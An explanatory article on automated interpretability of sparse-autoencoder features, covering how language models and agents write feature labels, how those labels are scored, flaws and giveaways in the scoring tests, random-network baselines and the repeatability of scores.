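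To estimate how common these errors are, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels of the first 50 features of one SAE for Gemma 2 2B by hand. They rejected 19, or 38%. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the feature's inputs when its effect on the output explained it better, three were hard to read, and only two were factually wrong. With 50 features, the standard error from sampling alone is about 7 percentage points, and the reference was two people's judgement. Still, this is one of the few estimates that doesn't rely on a scorer.

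### Whether a better explainer helps

It does, up to a point. Paulo and colleagues had different explainers label the same kind of features and compared their median scores. The last column shows the correlation used in the original OpenAI work, on which guessing scores about 0.

| Who wrote the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
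| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A person (100 features) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| A random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Increasing the explainer's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised every score, but switching from the 70-billion-parameter model to Claude made little difference. Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not help significantly either. Paulo and colleagues say they had not tuned their prompts for Claude, and these models are all old now, so the levelling-off may not apply to current ones. A comparison by He and colleagues of GPT-4o mini with newer models suggests that it doesn't, at least on the test of writing new texts.

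The last column partly agrees with OpenAI's result from 2023. The person beats every model on correlation but does about as well as the larger models on detection and fuzzing, so whether models have caught up with people at labelling depends on which measure is used. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, reported that models and people find similar explanations.

### Giving the label more to get wrong

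Feature 5,021 would get a good score with the label "recipes" if the other test excerpts were about ministers and bicycles. An excerpt such as "heat the oven to 200 degrees" would show that the label is wrong, because it fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. Random text almost never contains a close negative like this, since most features are active on less than 0.1% of it. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) instead searches for close negatives by similarity, and finds that they reveal biases in existing methods.

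The same researchers divide each label into components instead of writing one sentence, and have the explainer revise it repeatedly in a branching tree of versions. Both changes improved the labels. A test can contradict one part of a structured label without contradicting the rest. For example, "Recipes, and within them lengths of time" is easier to correct than "cooking-related temporal expressions", because an excerpt about how long a ferry trip takes refutes only the first half.

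Another remedy is to allow more than one label. The method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives a unit several descriptions and scores how many unrelated concepts it seems to mix. For units that mainly influence the output, the explainer needs evidence of that influence. One feature that Paulo and colleagues studied makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, but has no simple pattern in its inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues base labels on such effects in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, which Puri and colleagues drew on. The paper notes that these labels are often more abstract than labels based on inputs, and that the two together sometimes give a meaning that neither gives alone.

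### Agents that test their own labels

A person who suspected that a feature was active on "can't" would check whether it was also active on "won't". Since late 2025, several groups have built language-model agents that run this kind of test. The agents propose a label, write texts to test it, read the feature's activations and revise the label.

Han and colleagues' agent, SAGE, uses GPT-5 in every role. It starts from the feature's ten strongest excerpts and four competing hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it writes a text that should activate the feature, runs it through the subject model, then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different text. It stops when it has accepted or rejected them all or run out of turns. If several survive, the final label includes them all.

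One of SAGE's examples is the "can't" feature from the model Qwen3-4B. Neuronpedia had labeled it as English negative contractions using "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", got zero activation for both, and narrowed the label to "can't". For a feature related to locks in computer code, SAGE wrote "He turned the lock on the door", found no activation, and added that everyday uses of the word don't count. A list of excerpts that strongly activate a feature can never show this, because it contains only cases where the feature is active.

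SAGE and the Neuronpedia pipeline both used GPT-5 and the same excerpts, so comparing them is a fair test of the procedure. Averaged over four layers in each of three subject models, the success rate of new texts rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia to 0.59 with SAGE. The correlation between predicted and actual activations rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71. Part of the first gain may come from practice, since SAGE's agent writes texts and checks whether they activate the feature, which is also what the test measures. The researchers also used only ten features per layer, so one feature can change a layer's average success rate by up to 0.1.

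*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports a similar improvement, but its main result is weaker evidence than it appears. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched ones that shouldn't, scores each label on seven measures, and revises it up to four times. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if the ranking includes the original label and all four revisions, a random order would put a revision first 80% of the time.

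By that standard, Gemini's revisions did no better than chance, and GPT-4o mini's did worse. Claude's result comes from 60 features. The original label won for 10 of them, and chance would give 12. Revision may still be useful, because some runs may have stopped early with fewer candidates, and a revised label can be much better when it wins. For one feature, the original label described expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The agent worked out that the texts were in informal French, which the label didn't mention, and all four revisions beat the original. Comparing the original directly with the final revision would show how typical this is.

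### An agent, a simple pipeline and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne tried to fix the 38% of labels they had rejected. They gave an agent tools for each kind of failure: sampling weak activations, writing counterexamples, changing a feature's activation to see what the model wrote, and saving notes. They compared the agent's labels for 27 features with labels from Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, and from human interpretability experts. The experts could also test prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both sets of automated labels and scored all the labels.

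| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The agent matched the simple pipeline, and the experts did much worse than both, producing the best label for only one of the 27 features.

This result probably reflects the scoring more than the experts' skill, as one feature shows. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. A careful reader with the human label would recognize every "so far" that a reader with Delphi's label would, and could go wrong only on excerpts with one of the other two phrases, which are unlikely to make up 40% of a test. Most of the drop must therefore come from the scorer's trouble in applying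 a longer label.

For another feature, the expert wrote that it anticipates a next word related to applications. This label scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the inputs. Even if the expert was right about the mechanism, the detection test could not measure that, because it only tests whether a label identifies which excerpts activate the feature. On the embedding test, which doesn't require a model to apply the label as a rule, the experts scored within two points of the others.

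As the researchers adjusted the agent's instructions to improve its score, its labels came to resemble Delphi's. It rarely used the tool for observing effects on output, which couldn't raise its score, and on one feature it spent 45 attempts rewording a label to gain 2%. A short script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi. These results suggest that the score no longer shows which labels are better.

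Parkhamchuk and Payne prefer another explanation, though they call the evidence weak. They suggest that all three methods are near a ceiling set by the SAE, because many features have no clean description. The pattern across features gives this some support. The best label averaged 91.6% when a single token accounted for at least half of a feature's activation, and 76.7% when no token accounted for even a tenth. But a less capable scorer would produce the same pattern, since diffuse features need longer labels, which this scorer handles badly. Having both a stronger model and people score labels for the same features would help separate the two explanations.

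Even so, Parkhamchuk and Payne found the agent's labels shorter and easier to read, and the agent labelled the television feature correctly. But its price is a serious obstacle. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so labelling the same number would cost between $585,000 and $2.55 million.

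### Labels without excerpts

Some explainers skip the excerpts and work from the feature's direction in the SAE's decoder. He and colleagues' explainer reads a sentence with a placeholder in it. At the placeholder's position, after the second layer, they replace the activation h with

h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) · v

where v is the feature's direction and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The fraction scales v to the same length as h, so that it is neither too faint to matter nor strong enough to drown out the rest. The explainer then continues the sentence with a label. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also insert directions into a language model, and train its later layers to describe them. When they inserted several at once, the model gave an explanation that combined their meanings, and reversing a direction changed the meaning accordingly. This is good evidence that the explanations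 depend on the vector, and aren't just plausible text.

Without excerpts, nobody has to choose between strong and weak ones each time a feature needs a label. But the choice may already be in the explainer's training. He and colleagues first trained theirs on Neuronpedia's default labels, which they treated as correct, although these are the labels whose texts worked only 16% to 38% of the time. They then had it write several labels per feature, generated texts from each, and trained it to prefer labels with a higher score

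s(e) = max a_t

where a_t is the feature's activation on text t, and the maximum is over all texts generated from label e. The success rate of new texts rose to between 27% and 58%. In metrological terms this is adjustment and not calibration, and the choice of a maximum has a side effect: a label needs only one text that works very well, so the training rewards naming the strongest trigger and gives no credit for covering the weaker ones.

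For the Dart feature, for example, the trained explainer's label mentioned the language, its core library, a particular file and several programming concepts. A text that combined all of these in one sentence reached an activation of 135.5, while the highest activation listed for a real text was 80.6. Researchers who study image models have for years deliberately produced examples that activate a feature more strongly than real data does.

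### Pictures by optimization

An image model's unit has an activation a(x) for every image x, so one can look for the image that makes it largest. This is activation maximization, also known as feature visualization. The usual procedure starts from random noise and changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the activation:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here ∂a/∂x is how much the activation rises per small change in each pixel, and η is the step size. After a few hundred steps the activation is very high, but the image usually looks like static because the formula doesn't favour recognizable images. Researchers therefore add a constraint, which affects the picture.

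The strongest constraint is to let a second network draw. An image generator G turns a short list of numbers z, its code, into an image G(z). Instead of adjusting pixels, one searches for the code

z* = argmax [ a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖² ]

and G(z*) is the picture. The term λ‖z‖² penalizes codes far from zero, which are rare and tend to give odd images. If ordinary codes follow a standard normal distribution, then −½‖z‖² is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of how common a code is. The method thus looks for a compromise between an image that activates the unit and an image that is ordinary by the generator's standards.

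A small calculation shows how those standards affect the result. Suppose a unit responds only to stripes, so that a equals the amount of stripes in the image. Suppose also that the generator learned from photographs in which only zebras had stripes, and that its code is a single number z, which sets both the amount of stripes and the amount of zebra. With λ = 0.25, the method maximizes z − 0.25z², which gives z = 2. The picture has two units of stripes and two of zebra, and a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects zebras.

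A different generator might control stripes with z₁ and zebra with z₂. The method would then maximize z₁ − 0.25(z₁² + z₂²), which gives z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, or stripes with no zebra. The unit and its activation are the same in both cases, so the zebra came from the generator and gave no information about the unit. With a real generator, nobody can tell from a picture which parts came from the generator rather than the unit. A generator can also leave out what the unit responds to most, because if it can't draw that, it will draw the nearest thing it can.

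Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) introduced the generator version in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*. Their generator had learned to rebuild photographs from an image classifier's activations. Its pictures looked almost real and were much more realistic than earlier ones. The same generator worked well for classifiers trained on other datasets, but only somewhat well for different architectures. The realism made the pictures easier to read, but it came from the generator and makes a picture more convincing whether or not its details have anything to do with the unit.

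*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such pictures help people predict what a unit does. The pictures came from a popular method that relies on simpler constraints than a generator. Participants looked at pictures for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants who instead saw photographs that strongly activated the unit, which the researchers had intended as a baseline, were right 92% of the time, and were also faster and more confident. The pictures were therefore informative, but less so than a few ordinary photographs, which take little effort to find. The correct answers came from the subject model's own activations, so this test is better grounded than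 most tests of labels.

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built circuits into a network that made activation maximization produce any images they chose, while the network still processed natural photographs as before. This is possible because optimized images differ from photographs, so a network can process the two through different pathways. Such deliberate manipulation proves little about ordinary networks, but the researchers also found that ordinary networks process optimized images quite differently from photographs. A picture may therefore correctly show what maximizes a unit and still be a poor guide to what the unit does in normal use.

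Recent agents use generated images differently. According to Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, they generate and edit images to find out what a neuron is selective for. Han and colleagues describe MAIA (2024) as a model that handles text and images and has tools for synthesizing inputs and finding strong examples. It designs an experiment on a unit of a vision model, looks at the result and plans the next experiment. OpenMAIA (2025) is a version built on open-source models.

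An agent like this could request an image of a striped sofa, and then one of the same sofa in plain grey. If the unit's activation falls from high to zero, the unit responds to stripes rather than zebras, whatever the generator tends to draw. The images are now test inputs, and the result is an activation measured in the subject model. But the images can still mislead the agent, for example if the lighting changes along with the fabric, or if every striped sofa has a zebra-skin rug in front of it. The agent would therefore need to check what each image shows, usually with another uncalibrated network.

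## How labels are scored, and what the scores certify

A label's score depends on how well the scorer's predictions match what the subject model did. But the predictions can be right for reasons unrelated to the label, for example because the answers can be guessed from the test items alone. A high score is then no evidence that the label is good.

### From a prediction to a number

The oldest method is simulation, which OpenAI used in 2023. The score is the Pearson correlation between the scorer's prediction s for each token and the actual activation a:

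r = Σ (a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[ Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (s − s̄)² ]

The bars mark averages, and each sum includes the tokens of all the passages. The table shows invented numbers for feature 5,021, the feature for lengths of time, on two four-word passages.

| Token | Actual activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| simmer | 0 | 2 |
| for | 0 | 0 |
| twenty | 4 | 6 |
| minutes | 8 | 8 |
| the, minister, has, resigned | 0 each | 0 each |

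The correlation is 0.96. It would be the same if the scorer had doubled every prediction, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. For example, the readings of a thermometer that always showed twice the true temperature in Celsius would have a correlation of 1 with the true temperatures.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced two yes-or-no tests that take less. Detection tests whether a label fits a whole excerpt, and fuzzing tests whether it fits the marked tokens. In fuzzing for feature 5,021, "simmer for «twenty minutes»" is marked correctly and "the «minister has» resigned" is not. A label that names the right words but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

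A common score for both tests is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ (share of active items answered "yes" + share of inactive items answered "no")

If 20 of 25 items are active, a scorer that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 0.8 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Other researchers use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen active item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which studies how much scores vary with the set-up, defines detection and fuzzing scores as AUCs.

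Intervention scoring tests what a unit does to the output. The researcher changes the unit's activation while the subject model writes, and then measures how much more likely the scorer finds the label z after reading the result:

S = average of [ log p(z | altered text) − log p(z | ordinary text) ]

If the scorer gives the label "words about reputation" a probability of 0.02 after the altered text and 0.005 after the ordinary text, S is log 4, or about 1.4. Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions of equal strength, which they measure by how far each one shifts the model's next-token probabilities. Otherwise, a researcher could force the model to repeat one word forever, and any scorer could describe the effect.

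### Blanks

A good score for a label needs to be compared with the score from a control. A chemist who tests river water for lead makes the same kind of comparison by also testing purified water, called a blank. If the instrument shows 4 micrograms per litre for the blank, a reading of 5 for the river is weak evidence that the river contains lead.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, proposes two blanks. One is a set of simple rules that never read the label or the text, and use only facts about how someone built the test, such as the position of a token. The other is the usual scorer with a shuffled label, meaning a label that belongs to another feature. By Chen's standard, a score is evidence about the label only if

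score(f, e) > S_G and score(f, ẽ) ≤ S_G

where f is the scorer, e the real label, ẽ the shuffled one, and S_G the best score that any of the label-free rules achieves on the same items.

The first condition detects tests that are easy to pass without a label. The second detects scorers that get their answers from something the rules don't cover, such as an assumption that unusual words activate features. Ideally, S_G would cover every rule that ignores the label, but nobody can list them all, so passing means beating only the rules that someone thought of.

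### Counting the marks

Chen applied this standard to fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. A typical run has 25 snippets of 17 tokens each, and 20 of the snippets activate the feature.

In the active snippets, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that snippet. Inactive snippets have no activations, so the software marks a fixed number of tokens in each. That number is the average count of active tokens per active snippet, rounded up, and it includes tokens below the 30% threshold. Suppose feature 5,021 has activations of 1, 5 and 9 on the last three words of "leave the dough for two hours". The software marks only "two" and "hours", but all three words count towards the average.

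As a result, inactive snippets have more marks, an average of 3.6 against 1.9 for active ones, and a program can do the test by counting marks. Chen's rule answers "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from the number the software gives inactive snippets. For one feature, every active snippet had one mark and every inactive snippet had two, so the rule got all 25 right.

| Method | Uses the label | Balanced accuracy |
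|---|---|---|
| Language models, from the stored runs | yes | 0.838 |
| Counting marks, knowing the number for inactive snippets | no | 0.969 |
| Counting marks, without knowing it | no | 0.905 |
| Checking for a mark on the middle token | no | 0.979 |

The 0.969 is the rule's score when Chen gives it a hint, the number of marks on inactive snippets. Without the hint, the rule finds the largest count in the run and answers "yes" to anything below it. Chen found that version after seeing the data, but then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, the result without the hint was inconclusive.

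The middle-token rule works because Neuronpedia cuts these snippets around the feature's peak, which falls on the ninth of 17 tokens in 91.3% of active snippets. The rule also depends on the software's random seed, which puts the marks in inactive snippets at the same positions every time, almost never in the middle. If those positions were truly random, the rule would score 0.880.

Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. A version of the original scoring code produced the same marks and also reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs, so the reconstruction is probably right. The flaw also appears in the default mode of current Delphi, the software from Paulo and colleagues. This mode always marks the same position in an inactive snippet, and a rule that checks this position scores 0.978 on items that Chen built with a copy of Delphi's method.

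### The right passage or the right word

Simulation has a different weakness. In the table for feature 5,021, a scorer could predict 3 for every word of the recipe and 0 for every word about the minister. It would have no idea which word mattered, but its correlation would still be 0.54. Chen separates the two kinds of success with a standard formula:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here η² is the share of the variation in actual activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. r_w is the correlation between actual and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between their passage averages. For the predictions in the table, the within-passage part is 0.60 and the between-passage part is 0.36, for a total of 0.96.

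A predictor that knew the neuron's true average activation on each passage, but nothing about individual words, would score exactly η. Across 400 neurons from OpenAI's 2023 project, η averages 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. Reaching 0.288 this way requires already knowing the true averages, but OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first, and predicting 1 for those five and 0 for the rest scores 0.227. GPT-4 never saw that order, so it didn't use this shortcut. The comparison shows only that a correlation of 0.160 on these passages is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 could find the right words.

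A label can earn credit for the right passage by naming the right topic. This credit is legitimate, but a single pooled score doesn't show how much of the total comes from it.

### The same tests without the giveaways

Even if a counting rule outperforms a scorer, the scorer may not be counting. Chen checked this in two ways, one of which was to see whether the scorers in the stored runs rejected active snippets that broke the pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted active snippets 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, while Llama 3.1 70B showed no clear difference. Neither scorer was less likely to accept active snippets with the same number of marks as inactive ones.

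The other check was to repair the items by giving each inactive snippet the marks of an active one. The middle-token and counting rules fell to 0.494 and 0.499, about what guessing would score. A local copy of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.861 on the original items, and its score changed by only 0.001 on the repaired ones. It had apparently been doing the task properly on the original items too, though those items alone could not have shown this.

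For simulation, Chen built new 64-token passages from ordinary web text, with the peak free to fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, its average correlation was 0.331 when given the real labels and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Always predicting the peak at the same position scored at most 0.015. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from within passages, so Jev was mostly finding the right words. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, also passed the shuffled-label check, scoring 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

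This is good evidence that a scorer can use a label's content. The margin over a scorer given every passage's true average (0.166) is less certain, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Chen ran. The correlation of 0.331 is also modest, accounting for about 11% of the variation in activations.

A score also depends on details unrelated to the label. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets, well above its 0.331 on the new passages. When Chen varied length and centring separately, 17-token windows scored 0.084 higher than 64-token ones, and centring the peak made almost no difference. So labs can't compare average scores unless they used passages of the same length.

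Chen did not find that published rankings are wrong. Features that scored well on the stored snippets mostly scored well on the new passages too, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Paulo and colleagues had reported slightly better fuzzing scores for a larger SAE than for a smaller one (0.76 against 0.73), and removing the giveaways left Llama's gap between these two SAEs almost unchanged. This is weak reassurance, because Llama's scores were higher for the smaller SAE, and the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The ranking test is also weak, since it covers only one scorer and 49 features. When Chen planted a giveaway in real data, the test detected no harm in any of 200 tries, but the giveaway hardly changed the ranking, so it is unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering.

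### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control keeps the scoring the same but replaces the subject model's weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with the Pythia models, a public family of language models for research, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the activations of the randomized networks and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score labels for 100 features from each SAE.

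The random networks often scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was visible in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and narrower in the largest (6.9 billion). The researchers also ran a harsher control that kept the trained weights but replaced the numbers representing each token at the input with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the pipeline can give low scores when there is nothing to label.

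One feature in a random network was active on the word "vegetables". Its label correctly named that word and scored an AUC of 0.960. Even random weights turn the same word into similar numbers each time, and an SAE can pick this up, so the correct label doesn't show that the network had learned anything about vegetables. A random network is therefore a suitable control for claims about learning, but not for claims about what activates a feature, for which the noise control is better.

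Other high scores are harder to justify. Another feature in a random network was active on the letters "thel", as in "Ethel", but its label described organizations and places where people gather, sometimes for children. The label scored 0.937. The giveaways that Chen found in fuzzing items may help explain this score, although nobody seems to have checked these particular items.

Heap and colleagues partly defend SAEs. Suppose a text's input numbers x are a mixture Dz, where z lists a few active causes and D gives each cause a direction. Multiplying by random weights W gives WDz, a mixture of the same few causes in new directions. The structure of language survives a layer of random weights, so an SAE is working correctly when it finds that structure. In small simulations, random networks even seemed to make the structure sparser.

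They also found that trained and random networks do differ in how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, and some features were active on many different words but still had accurate labels. In random networks, features were mostly active on one word or a few. Average label scores don't show this difference, because a label like "the word vegetables" is easier to get right than a label for an abstract idea.

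### Features that stay close to random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept a trained network, Gemma 2 2B, and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one version, each feature's decoder direction started random and had to stay close to its starting point throughout training. GPT-4o mini wrote labels for 200 features, then used each label to sort 100 excerpts by whether the feature was active. It was 88% accurate for the restricted SAE and 90% for a normal one.

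This result is less damning than it looks, because "close" is defined loosely. Directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting direction, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can meet this requirement and still have a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training favours. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers correctly calculate that a random start has practically no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with a given true feature, but this doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6 after training.

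The encoder matters more for labels because it decides when a feature is active, and in this version it could learn freely. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Random activation patterns therefore lowered label scores, but some features still scored high, so a high score does not prove that training found something.

Besides label scores, two other measures differed little between normal and random SAEs. A normal SAE scored 0.72 at identifying concepts from a single feature, and the best random version scored 0.69. On a test of editing facts in the model, the two scored about the same. Across repeated runs, most comparisons favoured normal SAEs, but about a third of the comparisons on these two tests showed no significant difference. Korznikov and colleagues criticise the measures and say explicitly that this is not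 a verdict against SAEs. They suggest requiring new SAE designs to beat these random versions by a clear margin.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose signal seemed to track the emotions shown. The standard analysis had not corrected for testing the thousands of spots in a scan. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 50 of every 1,000 spots by chance.

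*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a harder form. In its simplest example, some activations in a BERT model with random weights correlate with whether a film review is positive. A correction for multiple tests would remove most or all of these correlations. But no such correction helps with Heap and colleagues' result, where the scores are far above chance and look unimpressive only when compared with those of a random network.

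The paper's remedy is to state a null hypothesis, an explicit account of what the method would find if the claim were false, and test against it. Neural networks make this cheap. A researcher can randomize all the weights, or one layer, or take a copy from partway through training, and each of these tests a different claim. With B random copies,

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

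If a trained network beats all 20 random copies, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If one copy matches it, p is 2/21, or about 0.10.

The paper argues that many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies under other names. This is its reply to researchers who may think better methods will fix the failures without any new statistics. It exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to find hypotheses and a false one does little harm.

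Beating a random network also doesn't show which explanation is correct, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same data. For example, "cooking times in recipes" and "lengths of time" both fit a cookbook. According to the paper, this is the deeper problem.

### Scores that overlook a label that is too broad

Even with clean items, the scoring formula can give a wrong label a perfect score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In a common test, people see only the pictures that activate the neuron and judge whether the label fits. "Animal" fits all three, so it gets the same perfect score as "pet". A test that uses only pictures matching the label has the opposite bias, towards labels that are too narrow, and gives "dog" a perfect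 score. The right label scores highest if the number of pictures that both match the label and activate the neuron is divided by the number that do at least one of the two. "Pet" then scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

The researchers turned this into two checks. One randomly removes half of a correct label's matches, as if the label were too narrow, and the other adds false matches, as if it were too broad. A sound measure should drop in both checks. Of 18 measures, only five passed both: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap ratio from the pets example, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to the purity score of Puri and colleagues. AUC failed, and so did correlation computed on a mixture of the strongest passages and random ones, the method OpenAI used for its simulation scores.

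The choice of score matters for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 1,000 excerpts, which is much more often than most SAE features, and a label matches those 10 and 10 others. Half of the label's matches are wrong, and its overlap ratio is 0.5, but its balanced accuracy is ½ (10/10 + 980/990), or about 0.995, which looks almost perfect.

### Running a model on its labels

EleutherAI tried a stricter test, replacing the SAE's encoder with a language model that predicts from the labels which features should be active on a passage. The decoder rebuilds the activations from these predictions, and the subject model continues from them. If the labels captured everything, the subject model would perform as before. In early trials, replacing the whole encoder almost completely destroyed its performance.

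Some of that damage comes from the SAE, which loses information even with its own encoder. To isolate the labels' share, EleutherAI asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each feature in one layer of Gemma 2 9B was active on the last token of a passage. The 8B model identified 42% of the active features. The 70B version identified only 44%, so the scorer's size was probably not the main obstacle.

False alarms did more harm. The SAE has about 131,000 features, and only about 50 are active at a time. At the ordinary cut-off of 50% confidence, Llama classified about 9,000 features as active, including about 20 (40%) of those that really were. Its balanced accuracy works out at about 0.67, which would look respectable as a detection score, but only about one in 450 of its positive classifications was right. EleutherAI estimates that a usable replacement would have to reject at least 99.9% of inactive features.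 Raising the cut-off to 99.9% confidence wasn't enough, because Llama still classified about 170 features as active, almost all of them wrongly.

Predicting a feature's level of activity was harder still. Even when EleutherAI told Llama which features were active, Llama's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real values. These models are old, and a current one might do better.

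In this test, labels with higher fuzzing and detection scores gave more accurate predictions. When EleutherAI showed Llama each label's fuzzing score, Llama recognized 58% of active features, up from 42%, a bigger gain than from using the larger model.

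## Repeatability, and what agreement between models shows

Labels with higher scores gave better predictions in EleutherAI's test. But a score can only help a researcher choose between labels or features if it comes out about the same on another run. Researchers can check this without knowing the correct label, which makes repeatability one of the easiest properties of an instrument to test.

### Splitting up the variation

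Suppose three technicians each measure the same twenty steel rods twice. Their readings vary because the rods differ in length, the technicians have slightly different habits, and one technician's readings of the same rod scatter. If these causes are independent, their variances add, and a metrologist can estimate each one separately. The gap between a technician's two readings of the same rod shows the scatter. The gaps between the technicians' averages, after allowing for scatter, show the effect of their habits.

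Suppose the variances, in square micrometres, are 16 for the rods, 3 for the technicians and 1 for the scatter. Repeated readings of one rod then have a standard deviation of 1 micrometre if the same technician takes them all (repeatability), and √(3 + 1), or 2 micrometres, if different technicians take them (reproducibility). Changing the laboratory or the sample would add further terms to the sum.

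The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between the things measured:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

For the rods, the ICC is 16/20, or 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor. But the result depends on the rods as well as the technicians. If the rods came from a precise batch with a variance of only 1, the same technicians would get an ICC of 1/5, or 0.2, even though they measured just as well.

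### Four scores under four changes

The experiments in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* treat SAE features as the rods and label scores as the readings. The subject models were Pythia-160M, which is very small, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. The researchers changed one part of the pipeline at a time, with up to 267 features per test:

- The corpus was the Pile or C4 (both general collections of web text), Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub.
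- The draw was one of five random selections of ten excerpts from a feature's 100 strongest.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- The wording was the original label or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash was always the scorer. The table gives ICCs for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
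|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing the labels barely changed their simulation and detection scores, so these scores seem to depend on what a label means. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, which might have made them easy for it to recognize, but on Pythia the two scores were about as stable when GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases.

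Scores were much less repeatable when new excerpts were drawn. For simulation and purity the ICC is about zero, so a feature's score on one draw barely predicts its score on the next. Differences between the labels were not the main cause. One Pythia feature got three labels that are identical as printed, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The researchers attribute this to the texts used for scoring. The prompt may also contribute, because the printed version asks for one number per text instead of one per word, and a correlation based on few numbers is noisy.

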